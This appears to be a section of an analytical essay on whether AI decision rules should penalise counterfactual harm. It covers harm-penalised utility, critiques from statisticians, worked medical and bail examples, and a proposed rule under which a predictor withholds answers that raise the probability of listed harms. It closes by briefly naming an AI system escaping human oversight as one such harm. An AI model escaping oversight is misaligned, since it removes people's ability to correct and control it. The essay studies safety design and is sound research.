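The penalty reduced harm by 58% to 70% and the average outcome by 13% to 16%. The researchers describe this as safer treatment without any compromise in effectiveness, which seems too generous.

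They recommend trying several values of ρ, since nobody can measure it, but their comparison is hard to interpret. The first two policies have the same rate of harm for all three values of ρ, although the formula implies that the rate should change with ρ. Perhaps the researchers used a single value of ρ to measure harm. If so, the table shows how the choice of ρ during training affects the policy, but not how uncertain the rates of harm are.

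In theory, the method is guaranteed, with enough data, to learn a policy that does almost as well as the best possible policy for the penalised objective and has a similar rate of harm. The guarantee doesn't keep harm below a particular limit. The proof also assumes that the estimated probability of harm is close to the true one. If the researcher supplies the wrong ρ, more data will make the estimate more precise but won't correct it. The agent could then learn to avoid treatments that rarely hurt anyone, or to accept treatments that often do, and the mistake would not show up in records of its patients' outcomes.

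## Whether safety rules should use counterfactual harm at all

A designer might prefer to leave harm out of the objective and reward good outcomes if mistakes about counterfactual harm never show up in the records. Richens and colleagues argue that no such reward reliably avoids harm, but several statisticians would keep counterfactual harm out of practical decisions altogether.

### The theorems on factual objectives

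Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it scores an action using only the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Survival rates, profits and ratings from human reviewers are factual. So is a reward that scores a patient's death lower on one drug than on another.

They call an action "strictly harmful" if some other action has at least as much expected utility and does less expected harm. Beckers and colleagues use "strict harm" differently, so "needlessly harmful" is a safer name. An agent that maximises harm-penalised utility never chooses such an action. But according to one of their theorems, an agent that maximises the user's own utility may choose one after some change in how outcomes depend on actions. Another theorem extends this to every factual objective, provided there are at least two actions besides the default. Both theorems assume that the user prefers the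 best outcome of each action to the worst outcome of any other action.

The proof relies on changes that no trial could detect. The earlier example of two treatments with the same survival rate shows the idea.

| Action | Survival in both environments | Share harmed, first environment | Share harmed, second environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
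| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 10% |

In the second environment, treatment 1 saves everyone who would have died and kills 20% of patients, all of whom would have lived. A factual objective depends only on how often each outcome follows each action, so it gives each treatment the same score in both environments. An agent that prefers treatment 1 is needlessly harmful in the second environment, and one that prefers treatment 2 is needlessly harmful in the first. An indifferent agent's objective counts as harmful in both, because Richens and colleagues call an objective harmful if any of its best policies is harmful.

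The agent could also treat nobody. This default action does no harm by definition, so an objective that rewards only the default action is factual and never needlessly harmful. But it is useless, because it lets another 30% of patients die. The published theorem covers every factual objective, including this one, so it seems slightly too strong. The proof avoids this case by restricting which actions the agent can choose.

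### Whom the theorems should persuade

An agent that maximises the user's utility can cause needless harm only when another action has exactly the same expected utility as the one it chooses, since no action can have a higher one. The theorem therefore shows that this agent may break ties badly. An agent that maximises harm-penalised utility also chooses differently when there is no tie. With λ above 3, it withholds treatment 2 even when the alternative is no treatment, and the theorem gives no reason to accept that choice.

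The theorems also assume the counterfactual definition of harm. Someone who judges treatments only by survival will see no relevant difference between the two environments in the table, and so will not consider it a mistake to treat them alike.

A harm-averse agent also cannot use data to tell the environments apart. Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that manages Alice's health and learns from feedback by clinicians, who penalise harmful treatments. The assistant appears safe, but after some change in the environment it becomes needlessly harmful, and retraining doesn't help. But retraining would not reveal the change to a harm-averse assistant either. The guarantee for harm-penalised utility assumes that the agent knows the true causal model. An agent that has to use the upper limit on harm instead is indifferent between the two treatments, so it is needlessly harmful by the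 same standard.

Their numerical example of such a change has a related problem, because it depends on an assumption about hidden noise. They add noise to the aripiprazole model that makes untreated patients' symptoms vary widely and has less effect at higher doses. They state that a variance-averse agent will then choose a dose with less benefit and more harm than the 19.3 mg that maximises average improvement. In the model as written, this agent chooses a dose between about 17 and 19.3 mg, which does less harm than 19.3 mg. Expected harm is about 0.59 points at 17 mg and 0.87 at 19.3 mg. The claim holds if a single random draw replaces the separate noise terms, which changes expected harm to 0.14 points at 17 mg and 0.10 at 19.3 mg.

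The theorems should still matter to someone who already prefers treatment 1 and knows how the treatments work. They show that a fixed penalty for deaths on treatment 2 cannot replace calculating harm, because the right penalty changes with the mechanism. In the table's second environment, the fixed penalty would push the agent towards the more harmful treatment.

### Learning from patients' own choices

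Mueller and Pearl made a more practical case in 2023, arguing that decisions about an individual should consider how that person would respond to each option. This approach is attractive partly because ordinary records can sometimes provide information that a trial cannot.

Suppose that in a trial, 60% of patients survive on a drug and 30% survive without it. The drug could harm anywhere from 0 to 30% of patients. Outside the trial, patients choose whether to take the drug. 60% of them take it, and all of those survive. Three quarters of the 40% who decline it also survive.

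If the trial's patients are typical, these figures imply that giving everyone the drug would save 60% of patients and kill 30%. Those who choose the drug and survive make up 60% of all patients, which equals the trial's survival rate on the drug, so everyone who declines it would have died on it. Those who decline it and survive make up 30% of all patients, which equals the trial's survival rate without the drug, so everyone who chooses it would have died without it.

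But a doctor doesn't need counterfactual harm to use this information. Among patients who would decline the drug, survival is 75% without it and zero with it. A doctor who asks patients what they would choose, then compares average survival with and without the drug in each group, will follow their choices, and 90% will survive. This fits a claim that Sawant and Stensrud attribute to several critics, that certain notions of harm can be expressed without counterfactuals, though Mueller and Pearl had described this as impossible.

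### The case for average outcomes

Dawid has objected since at least 2000 that no data could test counterfactual quantities. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he calls Pearl's counterfactual approach to choosing whom to treat "utterly meaningless". Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided" and expect it to do real harm. They defend standard decision theory, which considers only the outcomes each available choice could lead to.

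In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) contrast counterfactual harm with "interventionist" harm. A treatment does interventionist harm if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. A trial can measure this directly, because the definition doesn't compare two outcomes for the same person.

Their most serious objection is that when the outcome is death, a policy based on counterfactual harm will generally let more people die. In the running example, an agent with λ above 3 and only treatment 2 available withholds it, so 50 in every 100 patients die instead of 20. A defender could reply that any rule against killing some people to save others has this effect. Such a rule is morally respectable, but people usually apply it to victims they can identify. Here nobody knows beforehand which patients the drug would kill, and every patient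 might reasonably prefer an 80% chance of survival to a 50% chance.

Interventionist harm also has a flaw, since it is zero in the flip model even though the treatment causes deaths. For yes-or-no outcomes, the two approaches differ only when someone weights harm and benefit differently.

### Russian roulette

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) shows what can happen when the weights differ. A player who must fire a six-chamber gun may switch to a seven-chamber gun. Each gun holds one bullet, so switching reduces the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7, and the player should obviously switch.

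If the results of the two guns are independent, there are 42 equally likely cases. The player survives with either gun in 30 of them and dies with either in 1. Switching saves the player in 6 cases and kills them in 5. Suppose that a death caused by switching counts twice as much as one prevented by it. The value of switching is then

½ × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21,

so the rule recommends the more dangerous gun. Harm-penalised utility gives the same advice for any λ above 0.2 if firing the six-chamber gun is the default.

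The advice also depends on assuming that the two guns' results are independent. Suppose instead that one random number between 0 and 1 determines both results. The first gun kills the player if the number is below 1/6, and the second does if it is below 1/7. Switching to the second gun then saves one player in 42 and harms nobody, so the rule recommends it. Each gun's risk of death is the same as before, and no player ever fires both guns, so observing who dies can't show which assumption is correct.

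Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is to average over the spin of each gun before comparing them. The value of switching becomes ½ × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, which is positive. But they would keep the original calculation for a choice between two snakebite antidotes. The first fails in the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and the second fails in the 1/7 with an unrelated condition. The failure rates match those for the guns, but here the result depends on who the patient is.

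The modeller therefore has to decide which randomness belongs to the person and which to the action. Gelman and Mikhaeil describe an awkward case where a company will lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, unless it takes a step that loses those whose number is divisible by 7 instead. The number determines what happens to each customer but reflects nothing relevant about them, so Gelman and Mikhaeil think averaging could make sense here too. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) also allows for irreducible chance by generalising Pearl's framework so that counterfactuals no longer require a deterministic world.

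Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) object in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that the remedy is ambiguous. Several formulas can express the same rule for outcomes of 0 and 1 but give different results once probabilities replace those outcomes. For the two guns, one such formula recommends switching and another gives −1/21 again. When there are only two options, averaging also removes the effect of the extra weight on harm, because halving a positive number leaves it positive. The weight can then matter only when the model distinguishes different kinds of people.

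Koch and colleagues also argue that the original advice can be reasonable in other settings. Suppose 5/6 of arrested people would avoid rearrest before trial if a judge released them, and 6/7 would avoid it if the judge demanded cash bail. Assuming independence again, bail prevents a rearrest in 14% of cases and causes one in 12%. A judge who worries more about harm done by the state than about crimes it fails to prevent might prefer release. But the judge could reach the same decision without counterfactuals by treating bail itself as undesirable. Release would be the better choice if avoiding bail were worth more than 1/42 as much as avoiding a rearrest.

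### Three tuberculosis treatments

Sawant and Stensrud's objection concerns choices among more than two options. In their hypothetical example, patients have latent tuberculosis, which causes no immediate illness but may later become active. They rank six possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects) and, for illustration, use the rank as the utility.

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Expected utility |
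| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists the weak drugs (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Suppose a hospital adopts a new treatment whenever it makes at least as many patients better off as worse off. Strong antibiotics leave a patient worse off than no treatment only if the patient develops extensive resistance and would otherwise have kept latent tuberculosis. Half of patients develop this resistance, and the drugs saved at most 1/6 of all patients from death, so between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients are worse off. Similar reasoning gives the other ranges.

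| Change of treatment | Share better off | Share worse off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None to strong | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Strong to weak | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| None to weak | 1/6 to 1/3 | 2/3 to 5/6 |

The hospital therefore adopts strong antibiotics and then replaces them with weak ones. At least two thirds of its patients are then worse off than they would have been with no treatment, so by the same rule it should stop treating them, and the cycle begins again. Ranking the treatments by expected utility avoids the cycle because it assigns each treatment a single number.

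The cycle requires both a baseline that changes with each comparison and a rule that ignores the size of each harm. Suppose the baseline is always no treatment, and the hospital subtracts the share of patients worse off from the share better off. Strong antibiotics then score between 0 and 1/3, no treatment scores 0, and weak antibiotics score between −2/3 and −1/3. Strong antibiotics either rank above no treatment or tie with it, and there is no cycle in either case.

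Counting the size of harms also prevents the cycle, even if the baseline changes. A hospital that uses harm-penalised utility adopts a new treatment only if the gain in expected utility exceeds λ times the expected harm. Every switch raises expected utility, so the hospital can never return to a treatment it has abandoned. In the example, all three treatments have the same expected utility, so the hospital never switches.

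Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that their rule treats small and large harms alike, and say they built the example to show the cycle as clearly as possible. Their objection is decisive against minimising the number of people harmed in pairwise comparisons, but it does not apply to the formula of Richens and colleagues, which measures the amount of harm against one default action.

The interventionist ranking also depends on an arbitrary input, the utilities. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Sawant and Stensrud say suitable utilities could produce any order of the three treatments. But patients and doctors can at least discuss how bad each outcome is, whereas nobody can observe how one patient's outcomes under different treatments are related.

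### What a fixed baseline costs

A fixed baseline gives a consistent ranking, but changing the baseline can change the ranking. The table shows the expected harm of each tuberculosis treatment, measured in ranks, assuming a patient's outcomes under different treatments are independent.

| Baseline | Harm of no treatment | Harm of strong antibiotics | Harm of weak antibiotics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
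| No treatment | 0 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Strong antibiotics | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Weak antibiotics | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0 |

Every option has an expected utility of 3.5, so the baseline ranks first however small λ is. Three hospitals with identical patients and values could each keep a different treatment, and each would consider the other two treatments needlessly harmful. When the alternatives are better than the baseline, λ determines how much better they must be for the agent to switch. Harm aversion therefore favours the status quo if existing practice is the default.

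Koch and colleagues offer a more general defence of counterfactual criteria. They prove that a decision-maker who cares about what would have happened under each option can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including the one that rules out cyclic preferences. To do so, the decision-maker has to evaluate each choice together with the outcomes of all the alternatives, and keep the full list of options fixed.

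This has a drawback too, because an option that nobody can choose may affect how the others are ranked. In one of their examples, whether a decision-maker prefers a to b depends on how often a third option, c, would have succeeded, even when c is unavailable. Harm-penalised utility can do the same. If a hospital can no longer obtain its default drug, its choice between the remaining drugs may still depend on which patients the default would have saved.

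Koch and Imai also proved in 2025 that the counterfactual criteria trials can measure are exactly the "additive" ones, which add up a separate score for the outcome of each option. Counterfactual harm isn't additive, because it requires the same patient to live under one option and die under another, and additive criteria ignore how one person's outcomes are related. A designer who wants a criterion that trials can always measure therefore has to give up counterfactual harm. With only two options, every additive criterion ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary utility, so the counterfactual approach adds nothing to the ranking.

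The interventionists therefore seem to have the stronger argument when a system chooses among treatments using only trial data. The argument for counterfactual harm is stronger when the mechanism is known, as it was for Alice's investment. Even then, the designer has to justify both the baseline and the extra weight on harm.

### Limiting the probability of listed events

A safety rule could avoid measuring harm to individuals by listing harmful events and limiting how much the system may raise their probability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes such a rule for Scientist AI, the system described earlier that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. The designers choose a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the probability of H if it releases the answer and if it abstains. It then calculates

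max(0, logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | abstain)),

where logit p = log(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the result is at least some threshold α.

"Release" and "abstain" are interventions here, so the rule compares two average risks and does not require knowing what would have happened to a particular person. The table compares the rule's inputs with those of harm-penalised utility.

| Modelling choice | Harm-penalised utility | Limit on listed events |
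| --- | --- | --- |
| Variables and arrows | Needed | Needed to define H and predict the effect of an answer |
| Baseline | A default action | Abstaining |
| How one person's outcomes are related | Needed | Not needed |
| Causal paths | Needed in some cases | Needed only if H mentions a cause |
| Values | The person's utility and λ | The choice of H and the thresholds |

The rule assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues, who proposed it, acknowledge that situations where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis, and that a system that takes actions needs a conservative default action or policy. The winding road example raises the same problem, since doing nothing there leads to a crash.

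The choice of H matters at least as much. In the running example, if H is the patient's death, both treatments pass, because each lowers the risk from 50% to 20%. If H is death from a reaction to the drug, treatment 1 still passes, but treatment 2 raises the risk from almost nothing to 20%, so the system withholds it. The rule can therefore distinguish the two treatments without counterfactuals, as long as someone can tell what killed each patient. But it counts every death from an allergic reaction, even when the disease would have killed the patient anyway. It also ignores benefits, so the system would withhold treatment 2 even if the alternative were no treatment.

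Measuring risk in log-odds can lead a system to block a tiny increase in probability and allow a much larger one. With α = 0.69, the system withholds an answer that raises the probability of H from one in a million to two in a million. It releases one that raises it from 10% to 18%, because the odds don't quite double. A designer who cares about the number of people affected would need a different scale, or a much lower threshold for events that are already likely.

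Many small increases can also add up, so Bengio and colleagues set a second threshold for the total effect of everything the system releases. They don't derive this threshold from the rule for individual answers. Designers have to check or assume that even a perfectly honest predictor would stay within it.

Designers could check the predictions for common events by randomly withholding some answers and comparing the results, a test that is impossible for counterfactual harm. But Bengio and colleagues have in mind events such as an AI system escaping human oversight or a single actor gaining excessive power. Nobody could run enough trials to measure how much an answer changes those risks, so the rule has to rely on the predictor's own estimates.
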